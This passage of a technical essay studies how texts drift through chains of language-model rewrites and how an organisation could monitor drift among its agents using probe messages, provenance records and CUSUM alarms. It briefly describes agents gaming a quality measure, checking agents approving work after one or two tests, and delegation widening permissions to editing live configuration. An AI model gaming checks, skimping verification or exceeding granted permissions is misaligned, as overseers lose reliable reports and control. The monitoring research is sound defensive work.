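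For 50-step chains, replacing repeats with new source texts roughly halves both standard errors compared with using 20 texts and five repeats. The design with 500 short chains has the smallest standard errors, but noise in the source scores would put its estimate of the attractor at 0.50 instead of 0.80. It also can't be used to check whether the chains keep moving after step 10.

Running only one chain per text provides no way to separate differences between texts from chance. A reasonable compromise is to run 70 texts for 50 steps (3,500 calls), run a second repeat from 20 of them (1,000 calls), and continue 10 randomly chosen chains to step 100 (500 calls). The standard errors are then about 0.06 for the strength and 0.07 for the position. The 20 pairs of repeats give an estimate of ρ. The analysis can also use the texts at steps 10 and 25, which require no further calls.

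If good source texts are expensive, for instance because people have to rate each one, more repeats make sense. The best number per text is approximately

M = √[(cost of a text / cost of a chain) × (1−ρ)/ρ]

With ρ = 0.6 and a text that costs as much as ten chains, this gives 2.6, so two or three repeats.

The 10 longer chains test whether the pull continues after step 50. If the linear model is right, their average score should rise by about 0.14 between steps 50 and 100, roughly three times the standard error of that change. If the chains have stopped moving, the average score should stay at about 0.56, its value at step 50.

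## Is the attractor in the model, the instruction or the measuring tool?

A reproducible estimate can still describe the experiment more than the model. A chain's behavior depends on the model, the instruction, the sampling settings and the software that passes the texts along, and the scorer affects what we observe of that behavior. *Lost Before Translation* keeps its transformation rule constant so that systematic changes reflect the transmission process. That works, but the process includes both the model and the instruction, so the result doesn't show which of them is responsible.

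### A transition that belonged to the probe

Vera Zúñiga spent four months on a mistake of this kind. In the token-ring experiment, the model redraws each token using only a few neighbours on either side. The radius is the number of neighbours on each side, and a sweep updates every token once.

To measure how much one token matters, Vera Zúñiga copies the ring, changes a single token in the copy, and runs both rings with the same random numbers and the same order of updates. Where a token's neighbours are the same in both rings, both rings draw the same token. Two identical rings would therefore stay identical, so any difference must come from the changed token. At first, the number of differing tokens after t sweeps is roughly proportional to exp(λt), where λ is the growth rate.

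The effects of a changed token could persist at higher temperatures but died out below a sharp threshold between 0.4343 and 0.4391. The measurements matched the exponents of a well-known class of transitions in physics.

The two rings became alike because both filled with mostly newlines. At a temperature of 0.02, 81 of the ring's 96 positions held the newline token. The model almost always picks its most probable token at that temperature, and for Pythia-410m, a small open research model, this led to a newline from 18 of 24 random starting points. Putting one start-of-text marker before the neighbours cut the most common token's share of the ring from 74.4% to 24.1%. The transition did not occur in masked models.

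Vera Zúñiga concludes that the transition is a property of the probe and not of any language model. This seems slightly too strong, because GPT-2 Medium did not freeze on the same kind of ring; its most common token held only 14.7% of the positions. The freezing apparently needs both this construction and a model that settles on the newline. Either way, this is not evidence of how these models write ordinary text.

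### Which measurements follow the model

Vera Zúñiga's test for such cases is to change the model with the construction fixed, then change the construction with the model fixed. If a measurement changes only when the construction does, it does not describe the model.

The test compared λ with a simpler quantity, the attractor share, which is the fraction of the settled ring that its most common token occupies. It used ten models and six constructions of the attractor share, one for each combination of two radii and three temperatures.

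| Check | Attractor share | Growth rate λ |
|---|---|---|
| Constructions where models differ more than seeds do | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Agreement between seeds on the ranking of models | 0.848 | 0.030 |
| Agreement between constructions on the ranking | 0.752 | ranking changes with temperature |
| Spread across models | 0.923 | 0.051 |

So λ is useless for comparing these models, but it does track a single model through its training. On an unchanged ring, Pythia-410m's λ rose from −0.02 at training step 256 to 0.19 at step 1,000.

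The models kept the same ranking by attractor share, but the share itself still depends on the construction, as the start-of-text marker showed. Text chains could behave the same way. One model's attractor might be more positive than another's under every instruction, even though neither model's attractor stays in one position across instructions.

Vera Zúñiga stresses that the ring is very different from ordinary writing. Normal generation never returns to a token it has already produced. When Vera Zúñiga inserted an error into ordinary generation by three Pythia models, the error persisted in all 32 trials for each model, so ordinary generation has no counterpart to the dying-out that defines the transition. A rewriting chain does feed its output back, but each call sees the whole previous text and writes a complete new one. The ring's numbers therefore don't apply to rewriting chains,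 but the test does, because it requires only that one can change the model and the rest of the set-up separately. Vera Zúñiga leaves applying the test to repeated refinement and agent loops as an open problem.

### Changing one part of a text chain

For a text chain, the test becomes a series of comparisons that use the same source texts and change one part at a time.

Rewording the instructions made little difference to the attractors that Perez and colleagues found for Llama3-8B, but changing what the instructions ask for can matter more. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations with language models, reran a telephone game in which 15 agents pass on a message. The original instruction asked the agents to be as accurate as possible. Without that phrase, the messages' similarity fell faster, and the difference was statistically clear (coefficient 0.011, z = 4.2).

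A third version told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The audit reports no statistical difference between this version and the neutral one, but that is weak evidence that they behave alike. The coefficient was 0.044, with a 95% interval of about −0.005 to 0.093, so the true difference could be much larger than the one reported as significant.

*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the instruction to be accurate as an artefact, because the aim of the original study was to learn about human rumours. Someone whose agents receive that instruction in normal use should keep it in the test, since it is part of the system they want to measure.

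*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* comes closest to a full set of such comparisons. It compares models within one debate format, replaces the supporter and opponent roles with two neutral discussants, and separately tries another embedding model. The models remained visibly separated after both changes, so it is unlikely that the debating roles or one embedding model created the regions, though the evidence is mostly visual.

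Temperature needs to be tested in the same way. In the revision chains of Wu and colleagues, the abstracts stopped changing completely only at a temperature of 0, but the region where they settled does not seem to have depended on that setting.

A useful control is a chain in which the model is instructed to copy its input exactly. Every property should then have a slope of 1, and there should be no attractor. If the texts still change, the cause is something other than the rewriting task, such as truncation or a formatting step. If the texts stay identical but their scores change, the scorer is inconsistent. Replacing the model with a function that returns its input, while keeping the rest of the software the same, separates software faults from the model's copying errors.

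### The same texts under different scorers

Researchers can change the scorer without running new chains. Meylan and colleagues scored one set of human chains with 11 language models, mostly small statistical models that predate today's chatbots. To produce the chains, 266 people played telephone online. Each person heard a sentence through background noise and recorded what they thought it was, and the next person heard that recording. One chain began with "your teeth begin breaking up the food by chewing it" and ended, 25 steps later, with "the key to it is upholding the law".

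Meylan and colleagues scored sentences by the probability that various language models gave them. For each model, they sorted the chains into four groups by the probability of the first sentence and tracked the variance between the groups' averages. With one exception at the last step, this variance fell to less than a quarter of its starting value under every model, and to about a tenth under several models trained on large collections of text. The slope is the square root of the fraction that remains, which is 0.5 for a quarter and 0.32 for a tenth. Strength is one minus the slope, so the same recordings give a strength between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the model used to score them.

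The groups became more alike by every scorer's measure. But each scorer sorted the sentences by its own scores, so regression to the mean may explain part of the narrowing. The sentences were also still becoming more probable at the end, so Meylan and colleagues do not say that the chains had converged.

A scorer that is a modern language model may favour texts by related models. If it does, rewriting by those models would give all texts similarly high scores for "clarity", even if human readers saw no improvement. Model judges also differ a great deal. In the audit behind *The PIMMUR Principles*, six recent models checked the instructions of published simulations for unnecessary steering. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%.

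Detecting whether a judge model favours its own family takes at least two writers and two judges. Suppose judge A gives an average of 8 to texts by its own family and 6 to texts by family B, while judge B gives both an average of 7. Judge A's preference for family A is then 2 points larger than judge B's. Generous scoring can't explain this difference, because it would raise both of a judge's averages. Human ratings of a sample are still needed to tell whether judge A overrates its own family or judge B underrates it. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), for example, checked the similarity of relayed messages with human readers as well as two model judges and an embedding measure.

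### Output limits and the ends of a scale

A limit on output length can look like an attractor. Suppose a model copies perfectly but the software cuts every answer off at 300 words. Source texts of 200, 400, 600 and 800 words then end at 200, 300, 300 and 300. The least-squares line has a slope of 0.15 and an intercept of 200, which gives an attractor at 235 words with a strength of 0.85. Extending the chains would not bring any text closer to 235 words. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit would show whether the limit is the cause.

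Some length limits come from the model's training. *LongWriter* (2024) investigated why models of that time rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words, and confirmed that software limits had not cut their answers short. The maximum length rose with the length of the longest answers in the fine-tuning data. This limit is a property of the model, but it shows only how much the model can write, not what length its rewrites tend towards.

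Experimenters can also fix the length even when they aren't studying it. Meylan and colleagues' software checked that each recording was about as long as the one before, so we would learn little about the speakers from a stable length in those chains.

Scores that reach the end of their scale cause a related error. For example, five comments might have hostility levels of 1 to 5, and a rewriting process might lower each by 5. On an unlimited scale they would end at −4 to 0, as far apart as before, so the slope would be 1. If the scorer cannot go below 0, all five end at 0 and the slope is 0. The formula then gives an attractor of strength 1, even though the process lowered every comment's hostility by the same amount.

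This problem may affect the near-zero toxicity scores in Perez and colleagues' chains. The texts did become less toxic, but the score may not distinguish a cold reply from a friendly one. Asking people which of two final texts is more hostile could show whether differences remain. Reporting how many scores lie at the floor or ceiling of the scale also helps. Vera Zúñiga goes further and uses checks that return "not decidable" when a quantity has too little room to vary.

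### Moving a settled text

A chain can stay at a steady value because something pulls it there, or because the model has stopped changing the text. A perturbation test distinguishes the two by editing the settled text to move it away from that value and then letting the chain continue.

Suppose a product description has settled at a positivity score of 0.8. An editor then makes it gloomier, without changing the product or the facts, until it scores 0.3. The table shows three possible outcomes, averaged over many repeats and compared with chains that continue from the unedited text.

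| Steps after the edit | Unedited | Returns to 0.8 | Stays put | Settles at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The plateau at 0.8 before the edit looks the same in all three cases. If the text returns to 0.8 after the edit, there is a pull toward that value, and the table also shows its speed. Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance, so half of the original distance is gone after about 1.4 steps and 87% after four. If the text stays at 0.3, rewriting had just stopped changing the positivity at the plateau. If it settles at 0.5, the edit removed something that kept the text at 0.8.

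In a chain where each call sees only the latest text, the edited text is simply a new source text, chosen to differ from the settled one in a single respect. A return therefore doesn't show that all texts go to 0.8, since texts on other topics might return to levels of their own. In that case the rest of the text must determine the level, because the chain has no other memory of it. Testing texts on several topics, with edits in both directions, distinguishes one shared attractor from many separate resting levels. (Resampling the next answer from inside a region, as Rance and colleagues did, shows that texts stay there, but not that texts outside it come back.)

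The unedited chains are essential because sampling alone makes runs diverge. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, inserted text into 30-step loops on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and sorted the results into clusters of embeddings. In the main set-up, where the model kept extending a transcript, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting 400 tokens of plausible continuation raised this to about 67%, so the insertion accounted for only about 32 percentage points of that rate.

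The change lasted more often when the loop kept more of its history. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. When it kept the full history, this share passed 50% with insertions of about 400 tokens and reached 75% to 80% with 1,500. A loop with a short memory may therefore seem to recover partly because it no longer keeps the inserted text.

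Kaplanski also tested loops in which each output replaces the previous text, as in a rewriting chain. When the inserted text became the whole state, nearly every run ended in a different cluster from the matching run without the insertion. When the model received the insertion for one step but its own output remained the state, only 12% to 32% of runs did. Kaplanski rightly warns that the first result mostly reflects the overwriting. Overwriting the text is still a sensible way to look for an attractor, as long as one measures whether a property returns. A topic that the edit has erased cannot return, because the chain keeps no other record of it.

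The edit can bias the results in two ways. A rewrite may remove an insertion simply because it is clumsy, so some texts should receive an equally large edit that leaves their positivity at 0.8. And if the editor tries several versions and picks the one that scores 0.3, the next score will probably be higher through regression to the mean. Having a second scorer confirm the starting distance avoids this.

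### What people do with the same texts

Chains of people can show whether a change is peculiar to language models or tends to occur whenever someone retells a text. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT the material from five earlier experiments with people. They used the version of 9 January 2023, which is very old by now. For each experiment, they ran five chains of three steps and told ChatGPT to summarise the story and make it shorter, omitting information if necessary.

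ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. It kept more of the details that fitted gender stereotypes than of those that didn't, more negative events than positive ones, and more social information than other information. It was especially likely to keep warnings about threats. Its summaries mostly gave ambiguous details a negative meaning, such as when a man took an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft.

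This is evidence of a bias in what survives, but not of an attractor. Most of the change happened at the first step, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield note that a single summary would have been enough to reveal the bias. Most of the experiments used a single story, so they could not test whether different stories converge. The researchers also did not vary the instruction. A request to shorten a story may favour details that are central to the plot, such as an affair with a professor, over less central ones, such as the weather.

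In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison by giving people and an equally old version of ChatGPT the same instructions. Both retold 116 stories, ranging from happy to sad, three times in succession. ChatGPT shortened the stories sharply at the first retelling and then changed little. People went on shortening them, and 55% to 60% of the concepts in each human retelling were new.

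Yet readers' ratings of how happy the stories were hardly changed in either group. The stories started at different levels of happiness, so their ratings could have converged, but they showed practically no convergence over three steps. People and ChatGPT got the same instructions but did different tasks, because people had to retell the story from memory on a new page, while ChatGPT had the text in its prompt.

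Whether texts get longer or shorter seems to depend on the set-up. ChatGPT shortened these stories, but in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, model agents tended to expand the messages they relayed, whereas people would have shortened them.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared chains in which a story was planned, written and revised twice. Stories on the same prompt had an average embedding distance of 0.53 when people wrote them and 0.19 when GPT-4 Turbo did. Between the first draft and the last revision, the human stories became more alike, with the distance between them falling by 0.11. The model's stories were already alike in the first draft, and the distance between them rose by 0.024 by the last revision.

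The writing prompt stayed visible throughout, which may have pulled human drafts back to the topic when they strayed. In one chain, the prompt was about an AI, but a draft had drifted to a young man asleep on a bench. The next writer turned the scene into an AI waking up in a body. The small rise among the model's stories need not mean new ideas, since Li and colleagues point out that paraphrasing alone can increase embedding distance. Up to six people wrote each human chain, whereas a single model wrote all the others, so some of the gap between 0.53 and 0.19 comes from comparing several writers with one.

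## How could an organisation of AI agents monitor drift in live traffic?

An organisation can measure drift by sending messages of known content through its own agents and checking what arrives. These probe messages play the role of the source text in an experiment. Ordinary messages also provide evidence, but it is harder to interpret because nobody controls their content, their route or how much they should change.

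Most experimental chains are linear and use one instruction. In a working system, one agent may forward a customer's complaint to billing, the warehouse and the legal team, and another may merge the three replies into one letter. The letter should differ from the complaint, so distance from the source is not a fault in itself. Incoming work also varies with the season and the news, and the agents change too. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use and found that 59% combined several models. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a workflow.

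### Drift along a path and drift over time

Path drift is change in a message as it passes from agent to agent, while calendar drift is change over time in how the system treats the same message. Either can occur without the other. If the third agent on a route always deletes warnings, path drift is severe, but a chart of daily losses stays flat. If a model update makes one agent's summaries gloomier, there is calendar drift even on a route with a single step.

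Changes in incoming work can look like calendar drift. Suppose an agent's output has a positivity score of 0.3 + 0.5x, where x is the score of the message it received. In January the incoming messages average 0.4, so the outputs average 0.5. By June customers are angrier and the incoming average has fallen to 0.2, so the outputs average 0.4, even though the agent treats every message as it did before. The outputs would also average 0.4 if the incoming average had stayed at 0.4 and the agent's intercept had dropped from 0.3 to 0.2. The organisation needs a record of the inputs to tell these two cases apart.

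### Recording which message came from which

Each message needs a record of its identifier, the identifiers of the messages and files that went into it, a timestamp, and the versions of the model and the instructions. The software around the agents should write this record. Cao and Dou had the agents themselves copy such a record along with each claim, and in their mixed pipeline Mistral 7B returned it complete in only 64.6% of cases. The next agent passed the same check 99.93% of the time, but the check compared its record only with the one it had just received, so a field that Mistral had already lost would not have counted as an error.

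The log should contain both the text that one agent sent and the text that the next one received. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) point out in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* that finding an omitted, altered or misrouted message requires both records. A log with only one copy of each message cannot show a difference between what was sent and what was received.

Branching also affects the statistics. If one complaint leads to 50 later messages, a mistake in the first summary can appear in all of them. The 50 messages are like repeats from a single source text, so standard errors should be clustered by complaint. Merging complicates this because two complaints that contribute to the same report are no longer separate groups. In a busy system, almost all messages may be connected after a few days, in which case it is safer to compare whole days or weeks.

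### Comparing late messages with their sources

The comparison should cover only what the task ought to preserve. For a reply to a complaint, that might be the order number, the amount, the deadline and any limits on what the agents may do. In an example from *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), permission to inspect a system becomes permission to edit its live configuration as one agent delegates to another. Such a change can take very few words, so the fact-by-fact measures of content loss work better here than embedding distance.

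An agent may have looked up a new fact that appears in its message, so new facts aren't always errors. If the record lists the database entry the agent used as one of the message's sources, the comparison can take that entry into account.

An organisation can monitor drift by following the same messages from step to step. Comparing messages that have taken ten steps with others that have taken two is less reliable, because difficult tasks probably take longer routes and their messages may have been different from the start.

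### Probe messages

A probe could be a supplier's notice with an order number, an amount, a deadline, a warning that applies only under one condition, and an estimate the supplier calls uncertain. The agents pass it along a real route, and the software blocks any payment or email at the end. A program can check the order number, amount and deadline exactly, but checking the warning and the uncertainty requires an entailment test or a human reader.

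Probes are more informative in pairs that differ in one property. For example, one version could present a fault as certain and the other as merely possible. If they differ by 4 points on a certainty scale when sent and by 1 point on arrival, the slope is 0.25 and the strength over that route is 0.75. Because both versions pass through the same system on the same day, many influences that affect them equally cancel out.

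Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, made a similar comparison in a laboratory. In each of 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns, three agents in sequence judged whether voters should recall an official, on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for). Every agent had the same official evidence, and the second and third also received the previous agent's stance, confidence and reason. In one condition, the first agent also saw ten social media comments that mostly favoured recall. They compared each of these chains with a matched chain in which no agent saw the comments.

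The comments shifted the first agent's stance by 0.171. The shift was 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, so 46% of it survived two handoffs. The first handoff removed 39% of the shift, and the second removed only 26% of what was left. The smaller second loss could mean that the shift levels off above zero, or it could be chance. Hsu and colleagues say longer chains would be the direct test.

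A search for the comments' claims in the agents' messages would have missed most of this influence. Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments, and when the reasons repeated none, the judgments still shifted by 0.147 on average. The matched chains revealed the shift because they showed what the agents would have concluded otherwise. The experiment used three models from 2025 and one random seed, so its exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

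### Projecting where messages are heading

The line that relates source scores to final scores in an experiment can also describe a single step in live traffic, where x is the score of the text an agent received and y is the score of the text it sent. Substituting each step's line into the next gives a line for the whole route. For example, if the first agent's line is y = 0.10 + 0.8x and the second's is y = 0.30 + 0.5x, the line for the route is y = 0.35 + 0.4x.

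A message that starts at 0 should therefore arrive at 0.35. If messages circulate repeatedly between these two agents, they should approach 0.35/0.6, or about 0.58. The separate lines also show that the second agent has the stronger pull, since it removes 50% of any difference between messages while the first removes 20%. For an agent that merges two messages, the regression needs a slope for each. Slopes of 0.7 and 0.1 would mean that the merged text mostly follows the first message.

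Routing can distort these slopes. If a dispatcher sends the angriest complaints to an agent with special instructions, a line fitted to all the traffic mixes the effect of rewriting with the effect of the dispatcher's choices. Assigning probes to routes at random removes this problem. Noise in the input scores still flattens the line, as it does in an experiment. A projection is valid only until someone changes a model or an instruction.

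### Comparing the present with a baseline

To detect calendar drift, an organisation has to hold either the inputs or their mix constant. It can run a frozen set of inputs through the current system every week, or it can sample real traffic in a fixed mix, say 50 complaints, 30 orders and 20 safety reports, so that a busy season for orders doesn't look like a change in the agents. The frozen set isolates changes in the system but gradually becomes less like the actual work. The fixed mix stays current, but its results will still shift if customers start sending different kinds of complaints.

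When the organisation replaces a model, it can run the old and new versions on the same frozen inputs to measure the effect of the replacement directly. The new version then needs its own baseline.

The threshold for an alarm should come from comparisons like those the monitor will make. *Recursive Governance* (2026) deliberately added drift to one agent in a simulated network. The first threshold, set by splitting the baseline data in half, was 0.126, and the agent received only a mild warning. With a threshold of 0.052, matched to the monitoring samples, the same agent received the most serious warning. The first threshold was probably higher because the halves were smaller and so differed more by chance.

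An alarm that goes off when the raw cosine similarity between average embeddings falls below 0.9 might miss a large change of subject. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) sampled up to 750 posts about every six hours on Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents write the posts. In April and May 2026, the average embeddings of consecutive samples had a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but this fell to between 0.36 and 0.39 when Kopteva subtracted the overall average.

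Some patterns in the Moltbook data disappeared under closer checks. For example, when Kopteva removed a straight-line trend from one measure, samples roughly five days apart had an average correlation of −0.16, which suggested a slow oscillation. The correlation shrank to −0.003 when Kopteva removed each month's average instead. Samples taken close together may also resemble each other because many agents respond to the same news, rather than because they influence one another. To test this, a monitor needs a separate record of outside events.

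### An alarm for slow changes

Suppose the organisation sends a fixed set of probes every day and calculates the average share of their content that is lost. Let z be this score minus its baseline mean, divided by its baseline standard deviation, so that a positive z means more loss than usual. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps the running total

C(n) = max(0, C(n−1) + z(n) − k)

where n is the day, and raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. If the first four scores are 1.0, −0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 and k is 0.25, the total goes from 0.75 to 0, then to 0.55 and 0.90. The allowance k pulls the total back toward zero, so ordinary ups and downs rarely accumulate.

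Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect. For a shift of half a standard deviation, k is therefore 0.25. A standard approximation for the average number of days until an alarm is

[exp(2ab) − 2ab − 1] / (2a²)

where a is k minus the true shift and b is h + 1.166. It assumes that the daily scores are independent and follow a normal distribution. With h = 8, the results are as follows.

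| True shift, in standard deviations | Average days until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 738 |
| 0.25 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 |

With an average of 738 days between false alarms, the chance of one in the first year is still nearly 40%. Adding a second chart to detect improvements would double the rate of false alarms, reducing the average to 369 days. The second chart may be worth having, since a sudden improvement can mean that the scorer has broken.

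After an alarm, the organisation can estimate that the change began the day after the running total was last zero, and compare that date with its log of model and prompt updates. Greater variation in the loss can also trigger an alarm, even if the average loss has not risen. In one of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation without changing the mean shortens the average wait for an alarm from 200 observations to about 15.

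The CUSUM can miss a jump that quickly reverses. A single score of 5 adds only 4.75 to the total, which may then fall back to zero. A second rule that raises an alarm whenever one day's score exceeds 3 would catch the jump. That rule alone gives a false alarm about every 740 days, so the two together give roughly one a year. Counting the probes that lose a large share of their content also helps, since most of the loss in long document chains comes from sudden failures. If one of 20 probes arrives empty, the average loss rises by only about 5 percentage points.

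### Correlated scores, many charts and uncertain baselines

Daily scores may be correlated because agents share a memory, or because a model stays overloaded for several days. Chance then moves the running total further, which makes false alarms more frequent. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to produce a false alarm every 200 observations produces one every 38 when neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5. For the chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8, the same correlation would reduce the time between false alarms from 738 days to roughly 100.

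On Moltbook, the average similarity of posts within a sample stayed detectably correlated with its earlier values for nearly four days. Scores from fixed probes may be less correlated over time because the probes' content doesn't change with the news, but the organisation would need to check this on its own data.

The usual remedy is to predict each day's score from the previous day's and plot the prediction errors on the chart. This restores the false-alarm rate but delays detection, because the prediction soon adapts to the shift. If consecutive days' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in the scores produces a lasting shift of only about 0.29 standard deviations in the errors. The average delay rises from 29 days to about 67.

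Running many charts causes a similar trade-off. An organisation with 100 such charts, all independent, would have a false alarm about once a week. To reduce this to one every 738 days across the whole system, each chart would need a threshold of about 17.1, and detecting a shift of half a standard deviation would take 65 days. *A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2017) uses this system-wide measure, the average time until any chart gives a false alarm. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the charts signalling at any given time. This suits an organisation that can investigate several alarms a week as long as most of them are real.

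Even a single chart with independent scores can perform much worse than the formula suggests if its baseline is short. The mean of 30 baseline days has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, every later day seems to have slightly more loss than usual, and false alarms come about every 133 days instead of every 738. A hundred baseline days reduces the standard error to 0.10.

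### How well have such monitors worked?

Few reports from deployed systems include measurements of drift between agents. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the systems they surveyed relied mainly on human evaluation and that 75% of teams used no formal benchmark. In 68% of the systems, agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, so unsupervised chains as long as those in the experiments were probably uncommon in 2025.

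Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide based partly on deployed systems, describes a "telephone game" in which every handoff between specialised agents loses fidelity, but gives no figures for the loss. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a pipeline that selected the wrong client record at its first step. Every later step passed its own checks, and the fault took several days to find. This illustrates why a monitor should compare late outputs with the original input, but it is only one anecdote.

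*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, a 12-part stability index. It combines measures of response consistency (30% of the total), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and behavioural boundaries (20%). Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index covers a window of the last 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

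All the paper's data are simulated. Its limitations section refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, but its methods section describes 847 simulated workflows with artificial correctness labels. Its headline result, a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, therefore follows from the simulation's assumptions and is not evidence about real agents. The same applies to its estimates of how well various remedies work.

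The index could also miss serious failures, because it is a weighted average. If all three coordination measures fell to zero while the other measures stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't below the threshold. If the windows move forward by one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions, so requiring three low windows in a row adds little protection against chance. None of the 12 measures compares a message with its source, so the index could not detect a route that has always deleted warnings.

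Hafez and colleagues propose measuring how much the current message helps predict the next one, beyond what the previous message already does. The current message's contribution is the share of the remaining uncertainty that it removes. If knowing the previous message leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and also knowing the current message reduces this to 1.5 bits, the contribution is 0.25. Replacing messages with others from different turns of the same conversation lowered the contribution by 87% to 92%.

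This is good evidence that the measure depends on which messages belong together, but not that it detects drift. Only eight of the conversations were between language models, each with 25 turns, and none contained a known fault. The researchers state that they did not evaluate an alarm threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay. The measure also does not assess correctness, so a pipeline that relays a wrong dose unchanged can have a high contribution.

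*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested drift alarms directly on language models, with poor results. The alarm rules were developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model had 18 dialogues with deliberately added drift and 12 without. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm detected 6 of the 18 drifting dialogues for Llama and 1 for Gemma within 33 turns. A simple threshold on another score detected 11 and 16, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues.

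These were dialogues, not relayed messages, but the failure to transfer matters for any organisation that changes its models. A third detector in the same study never raised an alarm, because its code omitted a term from the formula. A broken detector like this is hard to notice because a working one also stays silent when the system is stable. An organisation can test its detector by deliberately damaging some probes, for instance by removing a warning halfway along the route, and checking that the alarm is raised.

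### What a monitor can miss

A language model that judges live traffic may share the agents' preferences, so it needs the same checks as a scorer in an experiment. For instance, if both favour confident, tidy prose, the judge may give a higher score to a summary that leaves out the uncertainty expressed in the original.

Agents can also come to score well on the measure without preserving the content, even if they don't intend to. If developers keep revising the instructions until the probes score well, they will select instructions that preserve whatever the probes contain. Pandey describes a similar effect in a ranking system, where clicks rose while users' long-term engagement fell, and the team noticed only after several weeks. It helps to change the probes regularly and to keep a separate set that nobody uses to improve the system.

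Averages can hide the loss of rare but important content. Suppose the agents handle 1,000 messages a day with ten facts each, and 95% of the facts survive. In 20 of the messages, one of the ten facts is a safety warning. If the agents start dropping every warning, the average falls only from 95% to 94.8%. Warnings therefore need their own chart and many probes of their own, because even if 20 out of 20 warnings survive, the true loss rate could still be as high as 14%.

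The average can also be stable while individual texts vary widely. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that the average embedding of a day's posts on Moltbook soon became almost constant, with similarities close to 1 between days, although the posts remained very different from one another. Averaging thousands of posts cancels most of their differences and leaves the component that all embeddings share, so a stable average is weak evidence about any particular kind of message.

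Finally, a message that never arrives leaves no text to score. The record of which message came from which can reveal the gap if somebody checks it for sources that should have led to a later message but didn't.

### Responding to drift

The best-supported response is to let later agents consult the original text as well as the retelling. In 366 of the 576 handoffs in the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, the agent received a stance that differed from its own reading of the official evidence. Agents changed the stance in 42% of those cases, and on average they moved 24% of the way back to their own reading. In the linear model, that is a strength of 0.24 per step, with the receiver's own reading as the fixed point. But every agent had the official evidence in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the correction depended on having it. The agents may also have been returning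 partly to their model's usual stance.

Giving later agents access to a source preserves whatever it contains, good or bad. When all three agents could see the slanted comments, the shift at the second and third agents was 0.032 larger than when only the first agent saw them. An organisation should therefore attach the contract or the safety report, but not every web page that an earlier agent read.

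The format of the handoff also matters. When messages included both a stance and its reasons, the average stance at the second and third agents was 0.097 above what the models concluded from the evidence alone. The gap was 0.067 with the reasons alone and 0.021 with only the stance and a confidence rating. Removing the reasons would limit the spread of an error, but it would also remove any warnings they contained. Separate fields for warnings, sources and degree of support are a better choice. Cao and Dou found a large improvement with structured records, which is some evidence for this approach. Ordinary software should copy fields that must not change.

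Anthropic recommends fewer handoffs, for example by letting the agent that writes a piece of software also write its tests. It recommends using separate agents to check finished work, because they need little background. However, it warns that these agents sometimes approve work after running only one or two tests. This advice is based on experience, not a controlled comparison of drift.

An organisation can test any of these responses on its own traffic. For example, it could attach the source text to a random half of its probes for a month and compare the losses in the two halves. The models, workload and outside events would be the same for both halves, so a clear difference could be attributed to the attachment. If an alarm follows a model update, the organisation can run the frozen inputs through the old version to see whether reverting to it would help.
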